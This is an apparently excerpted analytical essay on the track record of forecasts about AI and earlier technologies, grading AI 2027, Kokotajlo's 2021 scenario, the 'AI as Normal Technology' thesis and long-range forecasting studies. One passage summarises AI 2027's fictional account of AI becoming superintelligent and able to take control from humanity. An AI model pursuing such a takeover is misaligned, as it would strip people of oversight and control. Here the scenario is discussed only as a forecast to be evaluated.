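AI systems now enter tournaments too. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, found that models such as GPT-4 Turbo did only about as well as the median of ordinary people's forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models were still worse than top forecasters on Metaculus. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best AI systems, such as one built by Cassi AI.

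In a separate series of contests, Metaculus compares a team of the best AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of its professional forecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* uses the logarithmic score described above, so a negative number means the bots did worse:

| Contest | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
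| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 |

A score of −20 means that the professionals typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. By early 2026 that advantage was about 1%, too small to be statistically significant on 99 questions. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. Adding bots improved the bot team only up to about ten members, after which it began to get worse, presumably because the later additions were weaker.

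These results don't yet show that AI can replace the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and estimates how they would do on newer questions. On some questions, participants see a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested had clearly beaten that price, so a program that copied it would have done very well without any forecasting skill. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that most resolved questions cover very short periods. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in finding flaws, but this one matters for anyone who wants to use AI to forecast distant events.

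Conditional questions may also be harder for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on questions such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute think AI has since improved at these questions but is still worse than top superforecasters.

On ordinary questions, AI has the advantage of speed. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes the company's program reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. But some habits that help on ordinary questions could hurt forecasts of AI progress. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on things staying as they are. That advice is sensible when 67% of yes-or-no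 questions resolve "no", as they did in early 2026. Following it in 2022 would have made forecasts of AI scores on the MATH benchmark even worse.

### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a more mixed pattern than the results on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad, which alone might suggest moving every AI forecast earlier. Prieto analysed 69 resolved questions from a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Across all the questions combined, he found no evidence of bias in either direction.

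The overestimates may be weak evidence about AI progress, because some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months can depend on conference deadlines. But they show that forecasters as a group can look too cautious or not depending on which questions they are asked.

A forecasting contest for 2025 produced errors in both directions too. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media:

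| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
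| Americans who call computers or technological change the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were much closer on benchmarks than the XPT participants had been, though they were predicting one year ahead instead of two or three. Half of them also expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were not a typical group. They underestimated revenue most. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the question, but revenue still grew nearly fivefold, when many had expected it to double or triple.

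Questions about when something will happen have the same problem as Alexander's early check of the 2022 survey, because only early arrivals can have resolved. Suppose forecasters know that each of 100 milestones is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next twenty years. After three years, about 15 will have arrived, all of them long before their median dates. Anyone who looks only at the resolved questions will think the forecasters were far too cautious, even though their forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The Olympiad question has this problem because participants forecast the year of the first gold medal. If AI had not won gold in 2025, the question would still be open. For the MATH and MMLU questions, participants forecast scores on a fixed date. Those questions would have resolved even if progress had been slow, so they are better evidence of a real bias.

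They are still not independent tests, because the same advances in language models raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. These questions also asked for the best score by any system, so a forecast was too low if even one company beat it, but too high only if every company fell short of it. Good forecasters should allow for this, but it is easy to forget when thinking about what a typical model will do.

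Forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores in several tournaments, with different participants and in different years, so they probably do tend to underestimate them. There is much less evidence that this tendency extends to the effects of AI on work. The LEAP panel's median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, and expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. The 18% figure is too low if forecasters underestimate the use of AI as they underestimated its revenue, but it could be too high if use lags behind benchmark scores. These questions won't resolve until 2030.

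## How do detailed AI scenarios fare when events are compared with them?

A forecasting tournament scores each prediction separately, but a detailed scenario combines dozens of predictions into one story. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely, so even a very good scenario will almost certainly be false as a whole. A grader can instead check the individual predictions, the order of events or their pace, but these checks can lead to very different verdicts.

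Suppose someone writes a story at the start of 2026 in which AI takes over claims handling at one insurer by the end of 2026 and at most insurers by the end of 2027. Banks follow by the end of 2028 and government offices by the end of 2029. In reality, every step takes one and a half times as long. At the end of 2029, a grader could report any of these results:

| What the grader checks | Result |
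|---|---|
| Events that happened by the predicted date | 0 of 4 |
| Events that have happened at all | 2 of 4 |
| Order of events so far | correct |
| Pace compared with the story | 67% |

The first row would matter most to a bank that dismissed its clerks in 2028 because of the story, but the last row would be more useful to someone revising the forecast.

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) takes the stricter approach to a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. It marks each claim as right, wrong or still open. Aschenbrenner had sketched annualised AI revenue of about $100 billion, but the most generous estimate in March 2026 was about $60 billion. The scorecard doesn't count this as a success, though someone grading the pace of progress would give partial credit.

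### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, wrote his first scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He describes writing a history of 2022, assuming it was true, writing a history of 2023 on that basis, and so on. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. At several points he had kept an event that seemed implausible because he couldn't think of anything more plausible.

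Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the story with him:

| Year | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "Bureaucracies" of models that call on one another and check one another's work | Similar to later agent systems |
| 2023 | Growing hype, and enough revenue to pay back training costs of over $100 million | OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $2 billion |
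| 2024 | No substantially bigger models | Companies trained some bigger models |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | It got worse |
| 2024 | The US restricts chip exports to China | It did so in late 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer | Correct |
| 2025 | AI becomes good at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation | This happened in late 2022 |
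| 2026 | AI assistants finally become useful | Correct |
| 2026 | Liberals and conservatives use separate sets of online services | This didn't happen |

The predictions about export controls and Diplomacy again show how much the grading method matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists both as mistakes, and both events also happened earlier in the sequence than Kokotajlo predicted. But these mistakes don't show that he expected too much. The controls arrived about 14 months after he wrote the story, rather than almost three years after, so by that measure events moved more than twice as fast as he predicted.

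He was also right about AI agents, but partly for the wrong reason. He expected companies to create them by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research. Someone who grades only outcomes would miss this mistake, but it matters because a forecaster who misunderstands why something happened is less likely to be right about what follows.

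Some claims are too vague to grade. Kokotajlo thinks he overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, but says his predictions weren't quantitative enough to show by how much. He also predicted that chatbots would stop flatly denying that they have feelings and give more interesting answers, and he calls that prediction partly right and partly wrong.

The story's largest error seems to be its prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would increase greatly from 2024 to 2026. Kokotajlo says he basically got this wrong, but he also thinks the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, because the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. The prediction of separate online services failed more clearly, since people would have noticed those.

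The story was much more accurate about technology than about politics. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who disagree with Kokotajlo about AI's future, make a similar point in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction. Kokotajlo answers that he slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and he says the number is already in the billions. Both claims can be true, because he could have underestimated how many people would use chatbots and still been wrong about how that would affect politics.

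One accurate story is limited evidence for the method. Kokotajlo helped grade his own work, and he says he was somewhat lucky with the exact years. He wrote the story for a workshop on such scenarios, and people talk most about the ones that come true. In 2021 he challenged future critics to show a story they had written that year that was as detailed as his and more accurate. That challenge is a fair way to compare him with other scenario writers, but it doesn't show how much anyone should rely on the best scenario writers.

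### What AI 2027 was meant to be

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027 in April 2025. The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Its AI agents are impressive but unreliable in 2025 and automate much of its coding in early 2026. During 2027 they fully automate coding and then become superintelligent, and AI becomes capable of taking control from humanity.

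In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, while accepting that more detail would make it less likely to be true. AI 2027's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but by publication he expected AGI a year later. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* gives the medians at publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen. Kokotajlo told the columnist Ross Douthat that AI 2027 was "just one particular scenario" and that he would now guess 2028.

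A scenario can show AGI arriving earlier than its authors' median forecast and still depict the most likely single year. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does, the median arrival date is more than six years away, but next year is still the most likely year, because AGI can arrive in a later year only if it hasn't arrived already.

Many readers treated the story as a firm prediction. In jessicata's list of AI predictions, Max Harms says its authors "predict a strong chance" that all humans will be effectively dead within six years. Others dismissed it as science fiction, and parts of it struck Collier that way too. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post to correct common misunderstandings of its forecasts. The authors' caveats didn't reach everyone who heard about the scenario, as also happened with the climate pathway RCP8.5, and the year in the title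 probably made the scenario look more like a firm prediction.

### How its authors graded it

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, concluded that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Roughly speaking,

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\text{time the story takes to reach a level}}{\text{time reality takes to reach it}}.$$

For example, in the story a company is valued at $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is between 33% and 50% of the story's pace. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland gives the team's figure for valuations as 44%.

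The pace of progress can be used to recalculate the story's dates. In the story, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this gives mid-2028 to mid-2030.

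The 65% is an average of very different results:

| Prediction | In AI 2027 | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months over its closest US rival |

The lead isn't part of the average, but the other three are. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Without grouping, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred grouping because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. That choice is reasonable, but it affects the projected date.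 The rise to superintelligence would begin in spring 2028 at 58% and in spring 2027 at 84%.

It isn't always clear which prediction to grade. AI 2027's graph of METR's 80% time horizon contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the trajectory on that graph, but 104% as fast as a central trajectory from the scenario's timelines model. The first figure is the fairer grade for what readers saw, while the second is a better test of the model.

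### A score of 17%

The lowest score was for "uplift", which measures how much AI speeds up the research that improves AI software. The authors' calculations put its pace at 17%. Second Thoughts calls uplift the most important part of the forecast because the later events in AI 2027 depend on it.

Uplift could have grown as fast as predicted and still produced the 17% figure. To use invented numbers, suppose the story has AI making research 1.30 times as fast in April 2025 and 1.54 times as fast a year later, but the true figures turn out to be 1.10 and 1.34. Uplift grew by 0.24 in both cases, but the story reaches 1.34 after two months, so the calculated pace is 2/12, or 17%. The authors say something similar happened. AI 2027 came out before METR reported a trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project later lowered its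 estimate of early-2025 uplift.

This explanation makes the score less damaging, but AI 2027 was still wrong about how useful AI was at the time of writing. Its authors also can't observe uplift directly. For 2026, METR estimates that AI speeds up coding by a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which it considers too low, while the average estimate in a survey of Anthropic's own staff was about four. Depending on which estimate is used, progress could appear far behind AI 2027's schedule or ahead of it.

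### The later grades

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure, which implies that an AI able to replace the leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028.

The rise from 65% to 75% partly reflects changes in the calculation, so it doesn't necessarily mean that AI progress sped up. The project dropped some old predictions, including those for computing power in late 2025 and for benchmark scores in mid-2025, which had been well above the actual scores. It also began estimating uplift separately for public and internal models. But some of the change was real. Lifland says that by then revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario's predictions and valuations had roughly caught up with them.

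An average pace doesn't account for events that take a different course from the story. In the section for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government combines the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. The AI Futures Project says this doesn't seem to have happened. If it never happens, it can't be included in the average. In the same section, Chinese models are about six months behind the best American ones, and the project found a gap of about seven months when it checked.

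Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the qualitative predictions for 2025 to be on pace, but some of these don't deserve much credit. One was that companies would write documents describing how their models should behave, which the authors admit was already true. Another was that developers would "frequently" update models. One reader gave this prediction only a B or B-minus and complained that the authors had never defined "frequently".

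Few independent grades of the scenario exist. Second Thoughts assessed it from outside, but relied partly on the authors' own scores and corrected its post after they replied. jessicata's grades for 2025 cover individual predictions by many people, not the scenario. The authors publish a spreadsheet of their estimates, so others could redo the calculation with different choices.

The most important part of AI 2027 also remains untested. A reader of Second Thoughts describes the scenario as two stories, one in which progress continues fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which AI suddenly takes over most white-collar work. Accurate predictions in the first story are only weak evidence for the second.

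### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as AI 2027. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy profoundly but gradually. Companies have to turn a new capability into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time, and a more capable model doesn't remove the delays at the later stages. American air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although modernising it would bring large benefits.

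They refuse to write a scenario because they think human choices could lead to very different futures. When the AI 2027 team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. Their view is harder to score without a scenario, but they make some checkable claims.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections. This has held so far, since the best AI systems were only about level with the best human forecasters in 2026. But they were well behind a year earlier, so the prediction could soon fail. It also allows the people to use simple automated tools. If those tools come to include the best AI forecasters, AI could hardly outperform the people using them.

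Their second prediction is that AI won't meaningfully outperform people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This is harder to test, because an AI that wins arguments or raises money for charity hasn't necessarily led anyone to act against their own interests. Experimenters also can't ethically try to talk people into seriously harming themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI keeps making itself better. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up makes that claim less certain, though it doesn't show that AI is sustaining the acceleration by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think obstacles outside the laboratory would limit the effects of self-improvement anyway.

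*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, rejects most of this. It argues against six of the essay's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Events could settle those two, but no forecast score could settle three of the others, which are about policy, such as whether governments should prepare for dangers that aren't immediate.

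### Do events so far favour either side?

The two sides expect many of the same things. In a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, they agree that AI will remain a normal technology until AGI arrives, which they think probably won't happen before 2029. They think AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. High benchmark scores and unreliable assistants are therefore little evidence for one side over the other.

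Revenue doesn't settle the question either. Lifland thinks its rapid growth shows that businesses are adopting AI quickly and should count for more than anecdotes about difficulties. Second Thoughts considers revenue extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but argues that companies would be paying far more for models if they were as useful as their benchmark scores suggest.

Both sides may have been too cautious about science. They agreed that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If the mathematical results announced in September and October 2026 are correct, that prediction is already in doubt, though they didn't specify whether mathematics counts as science or how much human help "independently" allows.

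Overall, events have probably favoured AI 2027 slightly, because it made numerical forecasts and several were close. But if what happened had a 30% chance under its account and a 20% chance under the rival account, someone who began with equal confidence in both should now give AI 2027's account only 60%, and that leaves out every other account.

### What could decide between them

The clearest test would come after AI fully automates coding at a leading company. In AI 2027, research then accelerates dramatically, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would expect other bottlenecks to slow it. If the company's models were still improving at about the same rate as before a year later, that would be strong evidence against the scenario. If they were improving several times as fast, and businesses quickly adopted the new models, that would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

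Some smaller tests have earlier deadlines:

- A version of the model behind AI 2027 implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR had measured about three hours by that spring. Covering the difference in eight months would require a doubling about every seven weeks, and METR may not have tasks long enough to confirm it.
- According to Taylor Lunt, whose prediction is on jessicata's list, AI 2027 implies that by July 2027 people will be able to make video games of 2025 quality in a month. Lunt predicts that they won't. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) adds that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself by the end of that year.
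- A comment under *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The two sides would need to agree on how reliable it had to be.

General impressions won't be enough to judge a scenario's accuracy. Matthew Barnett, also on jessicata's list, expects AI 2027 to look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around 2029, but he doesn't expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then.

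Grading by pace also makes it easy to excuse a missed deadline. At 75% of the story's pace, the video games would arrive in spring 2028 instead of July 2027. If full automation of coding took until the end of 2030, a defender could still say that the story was coming true at 30% of its pace. The authors would need to say in advance what pace would be slow enough to count as a failure. In August 2026 they also clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so if a government slowed development, the forecasts would no longer apply and a miss would not count against them.

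Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is similarly hard to test, because they say that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, but they haven't said what measurement would show that it had.

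## How accurate are technology forecasts over ten years or more?

AI 2027 is less than two years old, and AI Impacts did not run its first survey until 2016. To see how forecasts turn out over several decades, we have to look at older ones, most of them about other technologies.

### A hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list once the deadline had passed.

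*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how each judge rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). A 2 meant that a good prediction had come true, and a 3 meant that it might still come true. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% of all the forecasts met this standard. In computing and communication about 80% did, so the share in the other fields combined must have been below 45%. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

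Albright's rule was so strict that a forecast could fail even if seven of the eight judges thought it had come true. If seven gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was 2.125, which was too high to pass. The judges disagreed most about vague forecasts, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

A success rate of 45% isn't bad for such ambitious predictions. The trouble is that Kahn and Wiener were far more confident than that. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, and Muehlhauser thinks they expected about that share to come true. Someone who gave every innovation a 90% chance would have had a Brier score of

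$$(0.9-0.45)^2 + 0.45 \times 0.55 = 0.45,$$

much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. On a more charitable reading, they may have meant a chance as low as 65%, but that would still have scored 0.29.

Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, points out that someone in 1966 who projected the past rate of progress in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. The faster progress in electronics may have helped Kahn and Wiener's computing forecasts, because a forecast that something will exist by 2000 is still right if it arrives early.

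### Other old forecasts

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Experts were hardly better than anyone else. People were significantly worse at predicting the effects of technologies than the technologies themselves. The same was true of Kokotajlo when he wrote about 2026.

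*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Longer-range forecasts were less accurate, as Farmer and Lafond found for costs. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but a larger share of the events that experts predicted eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

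They also found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. This seems to conflict with the common impression, which *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* largely endorses, that technology forecasts are far too optimistic. Both can be true if the timing comparison leaves out forecasts of things that have not happened, such as undersea cities, because the error in their timing cannot be measured.

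In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more favourable verdict on forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. They judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, and more accurate for information technology than for technology with physical effects, such as weapons. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why. Albright attributes the accuracy of computing forecasts to sustained trends, in which falling costs allowed more people to innovate and so kept the trends going. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of computing power, but it is little help in forecasting how offices will use it.

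Energy projections are easier to grade because they are numerical. In 2025 Lopez and colleagues compared the International Energy Agency's scenarios with what happened between 1993 and 2022, and Pielke summarises the results in *Hits and Misses*. The agency's "outlook" scenarios assume current policies. They were close on total energy demand, which rose almost in a straight line, but less consistent on coal. The 2006–2008 editions projected a massive increase in coal power, and by 2010 the agency had cut that projection substantially. The agency's "normative" scenarios, which describe how the world could meet goals such as the Paris climate agreement, included far too little new solar power and too much nuclear power.

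None of these scenarios is a forecast, so a plan for nuclear power wasn't a bad prediction just because governments ignored it. The solar result is harder to excuse, because the agency's scenario assumed strong efforts to cut emissions and solar power grew faster than that even with weaker efforts. Extending the trend wouldn't have solved the problem either. Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation had solar supplying a fifth of the world's energy by 2027, and it still supplies far less.

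### Why the success rates disagree

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached about 370. A strict grader would mark the forecast wrong, while one who allowed a 5% error would mark it right. Another grader might look at the increase since 1972, which the forecast overestimated by about a quarter.

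Vague forecasts make accuracy hard to measure. A 1964 forecast said that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. Suppose that of 100 old forecasts, 30 clearly came true, 30 clearly failed and 40 are too vague to tell. A grader who counts the vague forecasts as successes will report a success rate of 70%, one who counts them as failures 30%, and one who leaves them out 50%.

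Forecasters who grade their own predictions have a reason to be generous. The futurist Andy Hines put his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that 78% of his own predictions were exactly right and only 3% wrong. Hines found Albright's much lower figure sobering. But self-grading may not explain the whole gap, because some forecasts are easier than others. A forecaster can build a good record by predicting things that are almost certain, such as that the world will still have more than five billion people in ten years.

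In 2022 two writers disagreed about the record of well-known futurists. Holden Karnofsky called it "fine", relying mainly on a study by Arb Research of predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. The programmer Dan Luu looked at a different set of people and concluded that those who applied a few big ideas, such as Moore's law or environmental doom, to everything generally did badly. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere thinks Karnofsky put a favourable spin on the research.

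Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a good record. Karnofsky was answering people who think it is hopeless to predict the distant future, and a writer who gets even a third of his bold predictions right is evidence against that. Luu wanted to know whose methods work, and for that purpose a third may be a poor result. He also distrusted futurists who claim credit for predictions that only vaguely resemble what happened, though a lenient grader might accept those predictions. The choice of forecasters matters too. Clarke is famous partly because he proposed communication satellites in 1945, so a study that starts from famous names will miss writers whose failed predictions everyone has forgotten.

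Luu found that the more accurate predictors knew their subject deeply and learned from their mistakes. This is plausible and resembles what Tetlock found about foxes and hedgehogs. But Luu already knew who had been right when he judged how well they understood their subjects, and this could have made the accurate predictors seem more knowledgeable than they were.

### Can we learn anything from the record?

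Muehlhauser reviewed long-range forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and concluded that the record is too poor to judge how well such forecasting works. Vague wording was one obstacle, but even precise forecasts can be hard to check. For example, a 1980 forecast claimed that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources had figures only for other years. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate their calibration.

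The lack of a baseline is just as serious. To judge whether Kahn and Wiener did well, we would need to know what other informed people expected in 1967, or what a simple trend line would have predicted. Fye and colleagues compared forecasts with random guesses and found that long-term forecasts did worse, but Muehlhauser doesn't find their model of a random guess convincing. The original forecasters also had little reason to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises went back to check the results.

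Muehlhauser tried to get better evidence by commissioning Mullins to check at least 400 forecasts. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) treats every forecast as a claim that something will first happen around a certain year. This works for a forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" by 1988, if someone defines "reliable", but not for a forecast that large corporate farms will remain rare. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

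*How feasible is long-range forecasting?* supports the view that we don't know whether long-range forecasting works, not that it fails. A commenter on the forum version objects that the question is too general for a yes or no answer. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can say who will be president of the United States in 25 years. Useful tests of forecasting use questions between these extremes.

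### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues tested forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave probabilities that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Fifteen of the forecasters were experts on nuclear weapons, nine were experts on border disputes, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

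The table gives Brier scores. "No change" means forecasting a 0% chance of change in every case. "Base rate" means giving every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that turned out to change. Nobody could have known that share in advance.

| Question | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
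| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts became less accurate as the horizon grew, but they remained more accurate than the non-experts, by 0.01 at five years and 0.03 at both ten and 25. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did become a declared nuclear power and 9% to the others, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. In forecasts about borders, both groups beat the simple rules, but expertise made no difference at any horizon.

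These scores look better than they are because the events were rare. All the nuclear forecasts together had a Brier score of 0.07 over 25 years, which Sempere says "isn't terrible", but someone who always answered 0% would have scored only 0.12.

The nuclear result also depends on just three countries: India and Pakistan, which tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea, which tested one in 2006. Pakistan's tests account for half of the ten cases in which the right answer was yes, because they settled questions from both years and at several horizons. The statistical test treats the cases as independent, so the evidence for the experts' advantage is weaker than its p-value of below 0.001 suggests. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and that history was fairly calm in those years.

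Forecasts of nuclear war show why a calm period can be a misleading test of accuracy. In 1997, nuclear experts gave an average 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Their better scores don't help us judge the more distant future either, because the two groups gave almost the same probability of nuclear use within 100 years (40% and 42%).

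### What carries over to AI

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear experts did better because the requirements for building a bomb follow from well-understood science, whereas no comparable theory explains when borders change. In AI, experts may be able to forecast computing power some way ahead, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. How governments and employers will respond to AI is more like the border questions. Few measures of AI change as slowly as the number of nuclear powers.

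AI forecasters get too little feedback on long-range forecasts to learn from their mistakes, as Armstrong and Sotala argued. They can get faster feedback by practising on past events whose outcomes they don't know, but the lessons may not apply to a technology without precedent.

It isn't clear how much skill at short-range questions helps with long-range ones. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project covered one to six months. Muehlhauser reports that superforecasters there were about as accurate a year before a question closed as four months before, while ordinary forecasters did no better than chance a year ahead. This is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining slowly over longer periods, but it doesn't show how accurate they would be over two decades. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with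 their views about long-run risks.

Sempere worries that short-range questions may even teach bad habits, such as always expecting little change. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year. There is about a 60% chance that it won't happen for 25 years ($0.98^{25}$), and in that case a forecaster who says 0% every year will have a slightly better record than one who correctly says 2%.

### Scoring forecasters before the outcome is known

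Ezra Karger, Tetlock and others have proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that won't resolve for decades. The organisers form two groups of good forecasters and reward the members of each for predicting the other group's median forecast. If forecasters expect the other group to try to be accurate, the easiest way to predict its answer is to work out the right answer themselves. The organisers can then pay people within weeks for a forecast about 2100.

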